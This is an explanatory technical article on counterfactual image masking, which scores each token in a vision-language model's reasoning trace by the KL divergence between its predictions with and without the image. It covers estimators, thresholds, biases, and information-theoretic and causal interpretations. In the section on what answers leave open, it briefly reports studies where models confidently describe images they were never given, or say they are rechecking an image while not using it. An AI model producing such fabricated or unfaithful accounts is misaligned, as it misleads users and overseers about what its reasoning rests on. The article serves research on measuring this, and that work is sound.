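# Counterfactual image masking: finding vision-dependent reasoning tokens with per-token KL divergence

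## Vision-language models and the idea of removing the image

Counterfactual image masking is a method for finding which words in a vision-language model's written reasoning depend on the image. A vision-language model is a language model that takes images as well as text. Many of these models answer a question about a picture by first writing out step-by-step reasoning, called a reasoning trace. The method runs the model twice over the same trace, once with the image and once with the image blacked out, removed or otherwise hidden, and measures how much the model's predictions change at each position. A large change means the image affected the prediction there. Researchers want this measurement because even a detailed answer does not show whether the model used the image.

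### From an image to a next-token distribution

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one as a long vector of numbers. An image has to be converted into the same form. *See What You Are Told* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual design, in which a visual encoder extracts features from the image and a projector maps them into the vector space that the language model uses for text. The features belong to small patches of the image, so the language model receives a sequence of image tokens. *Where To Look?* (2026) notes that each token corresponds to a fixed region of the image. Much of the literature, including *Angular Supervision for Visual Object Grounding in Autoregressive Vision-Language Models* (2026), calls these *visual tokens*.

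The model then writes its response one token at a time. In LLaVA-1.5, the model that *BTS* (2026) takes as its example, the image tokens come first, the question follows, and the response grows after that. At step $t$ the network outputs a number, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these logits into probabilities:

$$p_t(w)=\frac{e^{\ell_t(w)}}{\sum_{v}e^{\ell_t(v)}},\qquad \ell_t=f_\theta(I,x,y_{<t})$$

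Here $I$ is the image, $x$ the question, $y_{<t}$ the response so far and $\theta$ the model's weights. The probabilities add up to one and form the next-token distribution at that position. The model picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation. The prefix of a position is the question plus all response tokens before that position. The image can therefore influence a token directly, through the image tokens that stay in the input, or indirectly, through earlier response tokens that it influenced.

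The language model inside a vision-language model can do this calculation without an image, so you can delete the image tokens and run the same weights on the same question and prefix. *BTS* calls the resulting distribution "blind."

### What the text of an answer leaves open

A geometry problem shows why someone would want the blind distribution. *Spotlight on Token Perception for Multi-Modal Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2025) uses an example in which the question names a circle with centre O, states that AC is parallel to OB and that angle BOC is 50°, and asks for angle OAB. The diagram adds that OA and OB are radii, so triangle OAB is isosceles. If C is also on the circle, angle BAC is half of angle BOC, or 25°. Angle OBA equals angle BAC because AC and OB are parallel, and angle OAB equals angle OBA because the triangle is isosceles, so angle OAB is also 25°.

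A reasoning trace for this problem will probably contain a sentence like "OA and OB are radii". The model may have taken that from the diagram. It may have inferred it from the question, because textbook problems that name a circle O and points A, B and C usually put the points on the circle. Or it may have guessed, since "radii" is a likely word at that point in any solution about a circle. Neither the sentence nor a correct final answer shows which of these happened.

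Benchmarks give models many opportunities to take the second and third routes. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) found in *MathVerse* that questions in visual mathematics tests often repeat in words what the diagram shows. They sorted the question text into descriptions of what anyone can see in the figure, properties that take closer inspection (such as two lines being parallel), and essential conditions such as a length or an angle. When they deleted the redundant text from a sample of 120 problems, most models became less accurate, sometimes scoring lower than they did with the full text and no diagram. Two models, Qwen-VL-Max and InternLM-XComposer2, scored more than five percentage points higher without the diagrams.

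Newer models benefit much more from the image. On the analytic geometry problems in *FormalAnalyticGeo* (2026), removing the image lowers Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy from 77.6% to 36.0% and GPT-5.2's from 73.1% to 42.0%. GPT-5.2 could still solve many of the problems from the text alone, and benchmark averages don't show which answers needed the image, or which steps within those answers did.

The wording of a trace is no better a guide to whether the model used the image. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked frontier models about images that had not been supplied. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time, and these descriptions were not noticeably different from ones based on real images. Across six benchmarks, four frontier models kept on average 70–80% of their normal accuracy without the image. A model that can manage without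 an image may still use one when it is there, so these results do not establish that models ignore the images they receive, but they do make a fluent description weak evidence either way. *Mirage Probes* (2026) treats ungrounded answers as undetectable from the output alone, so it labels them by comparing responses with and without the image.

Even when a model says it is checking the image, that is weak evidence that it is. In *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) let models reason about one image, then appended a sentence such as "Wait, let me check the image again" while swapping in a similar image with a different correct answer. Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking answered 88.8% of the questions correctly when it saw the second image from the start, but only 34.1% after the swap.

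### Attention, correlation and intervention

An obvious alternative is to examine the model's attention weights. In each layer, attention brings information into a text token's position by taking a weighted sum of transformed versions of the vectors for that token and the ones before it. Plotting a word's weights on the image tokens over the picture gives a heat map that seems to show which parts of the picture the model used.

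A large attention weight doesn't necessarily mean that an image token matters, because the vector it multiplies may contribute little. Kang and colleagues found such tokens, mostly in the background, which attract high attention whatever the word is. Blocking them barely changed performance, while blocking the same number of random image tokens caused a significant drop.

Researchers had already debated this for text models. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, showed that very different attention weights can yield equivalent predictions, and concluded that standard attention does not provide meaningful explanations. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that this depends on the definition of explanation, and that the alternative weights performed poorly on a simple diagnostic test. The evidence from vision-language models is also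 mixed. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found almost no correlation between how concentrated attention was and whether the answer was right (0.001 over 3,090 cases), yet masking the top 30% of image patches cut accuracy by 8.2 to 11.3 points. *Seeing but Not Believing* found that models often attend to the right region while giving the wrong answer. In *Decompose, Look, and Reason* (2026), however, masking showed that attention can identify the regions that matter. The model lost 47.3 points of accuracy on a visual search benchmark when the regions it attended to most were masked, against 6.1 points for random regions.

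*V-SEAM* (Wang, Hu and Jiang, 2025) divides research on the internals of vision-language models into correlational and interventional work. Correlational work records what happens inside a model without changing it. The common example is probing, in which researchers train a small classifier to recover some property, such as an object's colour, from the model's internal vectors. If the classifier succeeds, the information is present, though the model may never use it. Interventional work changes something and observes the effect on the output.

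An experimenter can run the same weights on the same question and prefix while altering only the image, so any difference in the next-token distribution, aside from numerical noise, comes from that alteration. Medicine lacks this control because a doctor cannot both treat and not treat the same patient at the same moment, and has to compare groups. The meaning of a change in the next-token distribution is less certain, because the change depends on how the image was altered. Wang and colleagues warn that strong disturbances can push an input outside the data a model has trained on and produce misleading attributions.

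### Entropy and KL divergence

Running the model with the original image gives a next-token distribution $P$ at each position, and running it again with the image hidden gives another, $Q$. These distributions often cover tens of thousands of tokens, so we need a single number to compare them.

Entropy describes one distribution by itself. It measures how spread out the probabilities are, and so how uncertain the model is about the next token:

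$$H(P)=-\sum_{w}P(w)\ln P(w)$$

It is zero when a single token has all the probability and largest when every token is equally likely. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, describes how far one distribution lies from another:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_{w}P(w)\ln\frac{P(w)}{Q(w)}$$

For each token, the formula takes the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, then averages these logarithms, weighting each by the token's probability under $P$. The result is never negative, and it is zero only if the distributions are identical. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

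Suppose "OA and OB are" could continue only with "radii" or "chords". The model gives these probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 with the diagram, and 0.5 each without it. The KL divergence is $0.9\ln 1.8+0.1\ln 0.2$, or about 0.37 nats. Swapping $P$ and $Q$ gives about 0.51 nats, so the order must be stated. The entropy is 0.33 nats with the diagram and 0.69 without it.

A token can have high entropy and zero divergence. If the model gave both words a probability of 0.5 with or without the diagram, the entropy would stay at 0.69 nats and the divergence would be zero, because the image would not change the prediction. A number copied from the question, such as the 50°, would typically have low entropy and low divergence, because the model can predict it from the text alone.

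### Where the idea came from

Frank, Bugliarello and Elliott (2021), in *Vision-and-Language or Vision-for-Language?*, applied the intervention to an older kind of multimodal model, which fills in blanked-out words in a caption instead of writing a response. They blanked out a phrase in each photograph's caption and compared how well five models recovered it with the full image, with the matching object removed, and with all visual information removed. They removed an image region by replacing its features with an average over the dataset, which made the region uninformative but kept the input similar to what the models normally receive. Removing all visual information worsened performance by up to 25%, while removing only the matching object had a much smaller effect. In the reverse test, the models had to classify a hidden object, and removing the caption raised the error by only 1–10%.

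They argued for the method because it is simple, adds no trained classifier and doesn't require interpreting attention. A null result is also informative, because if removing an input changes nothing, the model was not relying on it. However, they reported an average over a dataset, and they measured how well models predicted the correct words, not how much the image shaped text a model had written itself.

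The step to individual tokens came from machine translation. *Quantifying the Plausibility of Context Reliance in Neural Machine Translation* (Sarti, Chrupała and colleagues, 2023) examines which words in a translation depend on the preceding sentences. French has a masculine and a feminine "they", and an English sentence alone may not determine which is right. In one example, the model writes "Sont-elles à l'hôtel?" when it has the context. The method then keeps that translation fixed, removes the context, and recomputes the model's predictions at every token. After "Sont-", the model without context favours the masculine "ils". Scoring the same words in both conditions keeps the positions aligned, which would not happen if the model wrote a new translation.

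Sarti and colleagues compared several ways of turning the two sets of predictions into a score, using 650 English–French translations in which human annotators had marked the context-dependent words. The KL divergence did as well as or better than scores based only on the probability of the word actually written, which suggests that the rest of the distribution contains useful information. A gradient-based estimate of the context's contribution did poorly. They also found that some translations were correct even without the context because the right word matched the model's default, such as a masculine pronoun, just as a model can guess "radii" without the image.

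With images, the same comparison first became prominent as a way to change what a model writes. Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*, were trying to stop models from mentioning objects that are not in the picture. They showed a model a black banana and gradually added noise to the image. The probability of "black" fell, and the model came to favour "yellow" and "green", the colours that text about bananas would lead one to expect. Their remedy computes logits for the original image $v$ and a noisy version $v'$ at each step, and samples the next token from

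$$\mathrm{softmax}\big[(1+\alpha)\,\ell(v)-\alpha\,\ell(v')\big]$$

where a larger $\alpha$ pushes the model harder towards tokens that the clear image favours. On a test that asks whether a given object is in a picture, this raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by up to 7.4 points. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025) disputes that contrastive decoding really reduces such hallucinations. The banana experiment does not depend on the outcome of that dispute, because it concerns how the distribution moves when the image degrades, and not whether subtracting the movement improves the answer.

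In October 2025 Huang and colleagues combined these elements for multimodal reasoning. They defined a token's visual dependency as the information that the image adds at that position, and measured it as the KL divergence between the next-token distributions with the original image and with an uninformative version of it, given the same prefix. They developed the measure for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards a sampled response when its final answer is verified as correct. Such training normally gives every token in a response the same credit, but they used the score to direct that credit towards the tokens that depended most on the image.

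## How the visual dependency score is computed

The procedure that Huang and colleagues set out comes down to five steps:

1. Give the model the image and the question, and sample a response $y_1,\dots,y_T$ one token at a time. Keep the next-token distribution at every position.
2. Hide the image to make a masked input, leaving the question as it was.
3. Run the model on the masked input and supply the finished response as text. The model writes nothing new here. It only outputs its next-token distribution at every position.
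4. Compute the KL divergence between the two distributions at each position.
5. Rank the positions by score, or apply a threshold, to pick out the tokens that depend most on the image.

The result of step 4 is the visual dependency score:

$$S_t=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_t\,\|\,q_t),\qquad p_t=\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid I,x,y_{<t}),\quad q_t=\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid I',x,y_{<t})$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model's next-token distribution, $I'$ is the masked image, and the other symbols are defined as before. Because $p_t$ comes first, the formula weights each token by its probability given the unmasked image.

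In step 3, called fixed-response scoring or teacher forcing, the masked run still receives every earlier word of the response, including words the model would not have written without the image. If the geometry trace has already stated that OA and OB are radii, the model can predict "isosceles" from that sentence in both runs, so the word may get a low score.

### Hiding the image

Huang and colleagues divide the image into patches of 14 by 14 pixels and black out each patch with a probability of 0.5, so about half the image stays visible. They draw a new pattern for each response, so a second run over the same response would give somewhat different scores. *Reinforcing Multimodal Reasoning via Token-Level Perception-Grounded Advantage Estimation* (Zhang and Liao, 2026) masks 60% of the patches. *Are We Rewarding the Wrong Module?* (Cho, Park and Park, 2026) compares predictions with and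 without the image.

*Not All Tokens See Equally* (Ye, Li et al., 2026) keeps the image tokens in the input but blocks all attention to them. A language model encodes each token's position, so deleting the image tokens would shift every later token, and that alone could change the predictions. Blocking attention leaves the text tokens in their original positions but prevents them from receiving any information from the image. The choice of mask affects which tokens score high, so a score means little unless the mask is stated.

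### The cost of the second run

A model generates a 400-token response in 400 sequential steps, because it must choose each token before it can compute the distribution for the next. When the model scores a finished response, all the tokens already exist, so it can compute all 400 distributions in parallel in a single pass. The calculation at each position uses only that position and the ones before it, so later tokens don't affect the result.

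In reinforcement learning, the masked pass is the only added computation. The training update already uses the probability that the model gave each token when it wrote the response, because it divides the updated model's probability by that number. Huang and colleagues compared training time with and without the score. It rose from 15.5 to 17.0 hours (9.7%) for a 7-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs, and from 91.2 to 100.3 hours (10.0%) for a 32-billion-parameter model on 32 GPUs. Ye and colleagues report a similar increase for a 3-billion-parameter model, from 25.4 to 28.1 hours (10.6%).

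These percentages are small partly because training also uses compute to write the responses and update the model's weights. If you only want to analyse traces, it is better to compare scoring with the compute needed to write them. Zhang and Liao studied 12,800 responses to 100 questions, averaging 418 tokens for correct responses and 547 for incorrect ones. The model had to write about 6.2 million tokens in total, and scoring them all takes 12,800 masked passes, one per response. An analyst who has saved only the text needs a second pass per response to recover the original-input distributions.

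The method requires a model that returns its probabilities for text you supply. In practice this favours models with public weights, and all four of these groups used models from Alibaba's open-weight Qwen-VL family.

### The full sum and the one-token estimate

The KL divergence for each response token is a sum over the whole vocabulary, which Ye and colleagues put at more than 100,000 tokens. A response of 2,048 tokens, the longest they allowed, therefore needs over 200 million probabilities for each of the two inputs. At two bytes per probability, that is about 0.4 gigabytes per input, and a training step scores many responses. Ye and colleagues call the full calculation "practically prohibitive" and say it also accumulates numerical noise from the many very unlikely tokens.

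They use an estimate that needs only the token the model actually wrote. Let $r_t$ be the probability of that token with the masked input, divided by its probability with the original input. The estimate is

$$\hat S_t=r_t-1-\ln r_t,\qquad r_t=\frac{q_t(y_t)}{p_t(y_t)}$$

Ye and colleagues credit this formula to a 2020 blog post by John Schulman. To see why it works, start with the last term. If you sample a token from $p_t$ many times and average $-\ln r_t$, you get the KL divergence, because that average is how the divergence is defined. But $-\ln r_t$ is negative whenever the written token was more likely without the image, which is awkward for a measure that should never fall below zero. Adding $r_t-1$ fixes this. The logarithm of a positive number is never larger than the number minus one, so the whole expression cannot be negative. The addition also leaves the average unchanged, because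 $r_t$ averages to one:

$$\sum_w p_t(w)\,\frac{q_t(w)}{p_t(w)}=\sum_w q_t(w)=1$$

Huang and colleagues are less explicit about what they compute. Their definition compares full distributions and their pseudocode stores them, but they describe the implementation as a "memory-efficient estimation of the true KL value". In their implementation appendix, they name the function as `low_var_kl`, from the open-source training framework EasyR1. Ye and colleagues built their method on the same framework and describe their formula as a low-variance estimator, so Huang and colleagues almost certainly used the one-token estimate too. They criticize a simpler score, the drop in the written token's probability, for ignoring the rest of the distribution, but a one-token estimate is calculated from the same two probabilities.

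### A worked example

Leng and colleagues' black banana can illustrate the calculation. Suppose a model has written "The banana is" and only three words can follow. The probabilities in this example are invented.

| Next token | With image, $p$ | Without image, $q$ | $r=q/p$ | $-\ln r$ | $r-1-\ln r$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| black | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.056 | 2.89 | 1.95 |
| green | 0.05 | 0.15 | 3 | −1.10 | 0.90 |
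| yellow | 0.05 | 0.80 | 16 | −2.77 | 12.23 |
| Average, weighted by $p$ | | | 1 | 2.41 | 2.41 |

The exact score is

$$0.90\ln\frac{0.90}{0.05}+0.05\ln\frac{0.05}{0.15}+0.05\ln\frac{0.05}{0.80}\approx 2.41\text{ nats}$$

This number depends on the prefix and the image, but not on which word the model writes next. The estimate varies with that word, and is 1.95 for "black", 0.90 for "green" and 12.23 for "yellow". The average of these values, weighted by how often the model would write each word, is 2.41, so the estimate is unbiased. However, a trace contains only one word at that position, so it provides only one of the three values.

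The largest score goes to "yellow", which the image made 16 times less likely. The image made "black" 18 times more likely, yet "black" gets less than a sixth of that score. This is because the score grows roughly in proportion to $r$ when the image lowers a token's probability, but only logarithmically when the image raises it. If the model writes "yellow" anyway, contradicting the picture, the one-token estimate could rank that error as the most vision-dependent word in the response. The image does strongly affect the prediction at that position, so a high score is not wrong in itself, but the model did not take the word from the image.

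Such cases are uncommon. Since $r$ averages one, the chance of writing a token that the image made at least 16 times less likely is at most one in 16, and it is zero wherever the image makes little difference. But a rule that keeps only the top few percent of scores selects these extreme values, so even a small number of them can make up a noticeable share of the tokens it keeps.

The estimator is also known for its low variance, and it is very stable when the two distributions are close. At $r=1.1$, for instance, $-\ln r$ is about −0.095 and the full expression is 0.005. When the distributions are far apart, however, the full expression can vary more than $-\ln r$ alone. In the banana example, its standard deviation is 2.26 nats, against 1.47 for $-\ln r$. Because the distributions are close where the image hardly matters, the estimate is most precise there and can be least precise at the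 vision-dependent positions the method is meant to find.

Errors at different positions tend to cancel, so the mean score of a long response, or of all the numbers in a thousand responses, will usually be close to the mean of the exact scores. Claims about groups of tokens are therefore more reliable than claims about a particular word.

### When the estimate is biased

The average is correct only if the model samples its tokens from $p_t$. For tokens from any other source, the result is still non-negative but "no longer estimates either KL divergence", according to the documentation for PyTorch's *k3_kl_token_estimate*, which computes the same expression.

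Greedy decoding, in which the model always writes its most probable token, breaks the condition. In the banana example, the model would write "black" every time, so the estimate would always be 1.95 instead of 2.41, however often the measurement was repeated. The estimate can also be too high. If the probabilities were 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25 with the image, and 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45 without it, the exact score would be 0.51 nats, but the estimate for the most probable token would be 0.81.

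Ye and colleagues examined which kinds of tokens score high in traces they generated with greedy decoding, which they used to make the results reproducible. If they scored those traces with the estimator they describe for training, the scores are biased, and the bias may differ between kinds of token. The comparisons could still hold with exact scores, but the estimator's theoretical guarantee does not cover them.

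A milder version of the problem affects training. Huang et al. and Ye et al. sampled responses with a top-p setting of 0.99, which restricts the model to the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 0.99. The excluded tokens can be ones that the image made very unlikely, and those have the largest values of $r$. Suppose "black" has a probability of 0.995 with the image and 0.30 without it, and "yellow" has the remaining probability in each case. The exact score is 1.17 nats. Under top-p sampling, the model always writes "black", so the estimate is always 0.50. The missing 0.67 nats come from "yellow", which the model would write on average once in 200 samples without the top-p restriction.

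The one-token estimate is also not guaranteed to be unbiased when you score a solution written by a person or a different model. The exact sum still works, because it compares the two distributions at a position whatever token comes next. Outside training, it is less demanding than the memory figures suggest, because an analyst with a few hundred traces can compute the sum for a few positions at a time and discard the distributions afterwards. Zhang and Liao write their score as an explicit sum over the vocabulary, which is the better choice for studying individual tokens.

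### From scores to a set of tokens

The scores are continuous, and the formula doesn't define a cutoff for calling a token "vision-dependent". Each group has set the cutoff differently.

Huang and colleagues take the highest-scoring 40% of tokens in each response. In their training method only those tokens contribute to the update of the model's weights. They chose 40% because it gave the best benchmark accuracy among the shares they tried, so the figure is a training setting and not an estimate of how many tokens need the image. They also tested a gradual version. It converts the scores in a response to $Z_t$, the number of standard deviations above or below that response's mean, and gives each token the weight

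$$w_t=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(Z_t-c)}}$$

with $c$ set so that the weights average 0.4. Every token then keeps some influence, and the total influence matches that of the 40% rule.

Cho and colleagues needed a much smaller set because they were studying how the tokens most sensitive to the image respond to written descriptions of visual facts. They took the top 3% of the reasoning tokens in each response, rounding the count up and breaking ties by token order. This selected 33,180 of 1,050,423 tokens, which together held 74.1% of the total score. On average, a selected token scored about 88 times as high as an unselected one. They chose the cut-off by looking at how the share of the total score grows as more tokens are included. Going from 2% to 3% of tokens added 9.2 percentage points, and going from 3% to 4% added 6.0.

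Those numbers have no sharp break, but they do show how different the two rules are. On the same responses, a 40% rule would select about 420,000 tokens. The roughly 387,000 it added would share at most the remaining 25.9% of the score, so most tokens in a top-40% set may score far below those at the top. The 74.1% probably overstates how concentrated the score is, because Cho and colleagues also used a low-variance estimator. Its errors spread the estimates out, so the largest scores look larger than they are.

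Ye and colleagues do not fix the number of tokens in advance. They first compress the scores with a logarithm, then rescale them so that the lowest in the response becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1:

$$d_t=\frac{\ln(1+S_t)-m}{M-m}$$

where $m$ and $M$ are the smallest and largest values of $\ln(1+S_t)$ in that response. Tokens with $d_t$ of at least 0.4 count as visually dependent. In training, a token at the threshold gets a weight of 1, the highest-scoring token gets 3, and the weight falls to 0 for the lowest. A final step rescales the weights so that they average one over the response.

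The logarithm reduces the influence of extreme scores. Suppose the lowest score in a response is zero and the highest is the exact 2.41 nats at the banana's colour. A token then needs at least 0.63 nats to pass the threshold. If the model happens to write "yellow" and the estimate jumps to 12.23 nats, the threshold rises to 1.81 nats for every token in the response. Without the logarithm, it would have risen from 0.96 to 4.89 nats. Even with the logarithm, one inflated estimate can still change which other tokens pass. A percentage rule is less sensitive to this because an inflated score takes up only one place in the ranking, so it displaces at most one other token.

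All these rules depend on how a token's score compares with others in the same response. If a question can be answered from its text and no token scores above 0.01 nats, the 40% rule still returns 40% of the tokens, and the rescaling still gives the highest-scoring token a value of 1. Neither result shows whether the response used the image at all. A fixed threshold in nats could identify responses that didn't, but it would need a separate value for each model and mask, and none of the four groups uses one.

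Zhang and Liao's rule has a different purpose, which is to find tokens that behave unusually. They pair each token's visual dependency score with its entropy. For a given question they collect every occurrence of the same token, such as "radii", in the correct responses, and calculate the mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the pairs. A new occurrence with the pair $z$ is an outlier if

$$\sqrt{(z-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)}>3.03$$

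The left-hand side measures distance from the mean in standard deviations, allowing for the correlation between the two quantities. If the pairs follow a two-dimensional normal distribution, 99% of them fall within 3.03. A token can be an outlier because its score is unusually high or low, or because its entropy is unusual even though its score is ordinary. During training, outliers receive a penalty of up to 0.5, but tokens that never occur in a correct response receive no penalty. The selected tokens are therefore not the same as the most vision-dependent ones, even though the calculation starts from the same score.

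### The average over a trace

To compare whole responses, Huang and colleagues take the mean:

$$\bar S=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}S_t$$

They give responses with a higher average score, $\bar S$, more influence in training by using a multiplier that starts at 0.9 for the response with the lowest $\bar S$ in a batch and rises in proportion to $\bar S$. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the MathVerse problems that put most of the information in the diagram, $\bar S$ had a mean of 0.09 nats.

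A model can rely substantially on the diagrams and still have an average that small. In a response of 300 tokens, an average of 0.09 corresponds to a total of 27 nats. Nine tokens with 3 nats each would produce that total even if the other 291 scored zero, and so would 300 tokens with 0.09 nats each. The average also falls as a response gets longer. If the model uses the same nine facts from the diagram but takes 600 tokens to finish the algebra, $\bar S$ drops to 0.045, although the image contributed just as much. Averages are therefore most comparable between responses of similar length, but the correct and incorrect responses in Zhang and Liao's sample differed in length by almost 130 tokens.

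## What the score measures in theory

Huang and colleagues describe the visual dependency score as the information gain that the image provides. Ye and colleagues go further in an appendix and call it the "exact bits of information contributed causally by the image". The score is always a valid measure of the difference between two predictions of the same model. That difference can be interpreted as an amount of information, or as the image's effect on the reasoning, only under further conditions that the calculation does not guarantee.

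### The score and mutual information

Mutual information is the average amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Take a fixed prefix $s$ and all the images $i$ that could have accompanied it, each with probability $P(i\mid s)$. Let $p_i$ be the model's next-token distribution when it receives image $i$, and let $m$ be the average of these predictions:

$$m(w)=\sum_i P(i\mid s)\,p_i(w)$$

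This average is the right forecast of the next token for someone who knows the prefix and the model but not which image the model received. The mutual information between the image and the token, given the prefix, is the average drop in entropy from $m$ to $p_i$. It also equals an average KL divergence:

$$\mathcal{I}=H(m)-\sum_i P(i\mid s)\,H(p_i)=\sum_i P(i\mid s)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_i\,\|\,m)$$

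Ye and colleagues derive their score from the second form, but replace $m$ with the model's text-only prediction, $q$. They call $q$ "visually-marginalized", which means averaged over images. However, they compute it by running the network once with attention to the image tokens blocked, which does not average over images.

The difference this makes follows from splitting the logarithm in the score into two parts:

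$$\ln\frac{p_i(w)}{q(w)}=\ln\frac{p_i(w)}{m(w)}+\ln\frac{m(w)}{q(w)}$$

Average both sides over tokens, weighted by $p_i$, and then over images. The first part on the right becomes the mutual information. In the second part only $p_i$ depends on the image, and its average is $m$, so what remains is the KL divergence from $m$ to $q$:

$$\underbrace{\sum_i P(i\mid s)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_i\,\|\,q)}_{\text{mean score}}=\mathcal{I}+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(m\,\|\,q)$$

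*On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (Poole, Ozair and colleagues, 2019) gives the same decomposition for inputs and their learned representations. KL divergence is never negative, so the mean score is at least the mutual information, and equals it only if $q=m$.

Suppose two images are equally likely given the prefix. With one the model always writes A, and with the other it always writes B. When the image is masked, the model gives A probability 0.9 and B probability 0.1, perhaps because A is the more common word in such sentences. The score is $\ln(1/0.9)=0.105$ nats for the A image and $\ln(1/0.1)=2.303$ nats for the B image, so the mean is 1.204 nats. The mutual information is $\ln 2=0.693$ nats, because the image settles a choice between two equally likely tokens. The other 0.511 nats, more than two fifths of the mean score, comes from the model's preference for A when the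 image is masked. It equals the KL divergence from the average prediction, (0.5, 0.5), to the masked prediction, (0.9, 0.1).

The score can even be positive when the image carries no information about the token. In the earlier example of "radii" and "chords", suppose the model gives "radii" a probability of 0.9 with every diagram that could accompany the prefix. The choice of diagram then has no effect on the next word, so the mutual information is zero. If hiding the diagram lowers the probability to 0.5, the position still scores 0.37 nats for every diagram, because the model is responding to the presence of a diagram and not to its content.

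Both $m$ and $q$ depend on the prefix, so this mismatch can be large at one word and absent at the next. This variation can do harm by changing the ranking of tokens, which a constant mismatch would leave unchanged.

### Getting closer to the average prediction

The mutual information in the identity does not depend on $q$, so the mean score is smallest when $q=m$. Training the model to reproduce its own image-based predictions with the image hidden would therefore move $q$ towards $m$. Ordinary training does not have this objective. A vision-language model may have learned from plenty of text without images, but that text need not resemble solutions to diagram problems, and the model may also have learned to respond to a missing image by asking for one.

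Poole and colleagues describe another approach, which is to approximate the average by taking the mean of the predictions for other inputs in the same batch. For a reasoning trace, this would mean scoring the same response with several other images and averaging the resulting distributions. The images need weights, because some fit the prefix better than others. By Bayes' rule, those weights are

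$$P(i\mid s)\;\propto\;P(i\mid x)\prod_{k<t}\pi_\theta(y_k\mid i,x,y_{<k})$$

where $P(i\mid x)$ is the probability of the image given the question. The product is the probability that the model would have written the prefix with that image, and fixed-response scoring already provides it. If the trace has stated that an angle is 50°, a diagram that shows 60° gets little weight. Late in a trace, almost all the weight may fall on the original image, unless the sample contains many close variants of it, so a good estimate would need a large and carefully chosen set of images.

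A single unrelated image cannot substitute for this average. In the two-image example, replacing the A image with the B image would give A a probability of zero and make the score infinite. *VC-OPD* (2026) reports a related problem in practice. It compares several altered images in a training method that estimates how much each token depends on the image, and mismatched images did substantially worse than the others.

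The identity also requires $q$ to be the same for every image. That is true if the mask blocks all attention to the image, but not if half the patches stay visible, as in Huang and colleagues' method. If the visible half is enough to tell the A image from the B image, the masked prediction equals the original in both cases, so the mean score is zero even though the mutual information is still 0.693 nats. A partial mask can therefore make the score understate the information as well as overstate it.

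### From an average to a single image

Mutual information is an average, but an analyst usually has only one prefix and one image. Ye and colleagues therefore drop the average from their formula. Using a single prefix has a precedent in *Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which evaluates an established measure of causal strength at one state at a time. Using a single image is harder to justify, because the definition of mutual information does not imply a unique value for one particular input, as Schamberg, Xie and colleagues point out in *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2019).

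The two formulas for $\mathcal{I}$ show why. They have the same average over images, but for each image one gives the KL divergence from $p_i$ to $m$ and the other gives the drop in entropy, $H(m)-H(p_i)$. In the black banana example, the divergence was 2.41 nats. If we treat the masked prediction as the average $m$, entropy drops by only 0.22 nats, from 0.61 to 0.39, because the model is fairly confident of "yellow" without the image and of "black" with it.

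Ye and colleagues reject the entropy drop because it misses such confident changes of prediction and is negative when the image makes the model less certain. These are good reasons to define the score with the KL divergence if the goal is to find the tokens that respond to the image, but that choice does not follow from mutual information.

A single-image score can also be far from the average and still be the more useful number for someone reading the trace about that image. In an example from Schamberg and colleagues, winning a lottery has a large effect on a person's spending, yet the mutual information between the lottery and spending is close to zero because hardly anyone wins. Similarly, suppose one banana picture in a hundred shows a black banana, the rest show yellow ones, and the model always names the colour shown. With $q=m$, the black banana scores $\ln 100=4.61$ nats, while the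 average over all the pictures is 0.056 nats.

*Visual Contrastive Self-Distillation* (2026) describes the connection to information more cautiously than Ye and colleagues do. It treats the log ratio $\ln[p(w)/q(w)]$ for each candidate token as an approximation to pointwise mutual information, the change in a token's log probability when the image becomes known. It uses the prediction with the image content erased only as a "surrogate" for the prediction made without knowing the image. The visual dependency score averages these log ratios under $p$, so the same caution applies to it.

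*Entropy Is Not Enough* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which has an exact interpretation with any mask. It is the average of the KL divergences of $p$ and $q$ from their midpoint. If a coin toss decides whether the model gets the original or the corrupted image, this divergence equals the mutual information between the coin toss and the next token. There is no mismatch, because the midpoint is the true average of the two predictions. For the banana, the divergence is 0.44 nats out of a possible 0.69. But this is information about whether the image was corrupted, not about what the image shows.

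### Which causal effect the score measures

The causal interpretation needs fewer assumptions because the experimenter changes only the image, but the effect is always relative to a reference. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013) defines an effect by comparing one value of the cause with another. For the visual dependency score, the two values are the original image and the masked input. Blackening the image and deleting it are different changes, so each has a real effect, but neither is the only effect of the image.

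Pearl distinguishes total from direct effects with the example of a drug that causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin may also affect the disease the drug treats. The drug's total effect includes any effect of the aspirin. A researcher finds the direct effect by comparing patients with and without the drug while holding their aspirin intake constant.

In a reasoning trace, the image corresponds to the drug and the earlier words to the aspirin. Fixed-response scoring keeps those words the same in both runs, so it measures a direct effect. The total effect is the change when the model regenerates the whole response with the masked input.

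Pearl also distinguishes a controlled direct effect, which holds the intermediate factor at a level the experimenter picks, from a natural direct effect, which holds it at the level it would have had without the change. For one trace, the score measures the controlled direct effect of hiding the image, with the trace's words held fixed. If the model wrote the traces with the original image, the average score over many sampled traces corresponds to a natural direct effect, because the words are those the model would have written had the image not been hidden.

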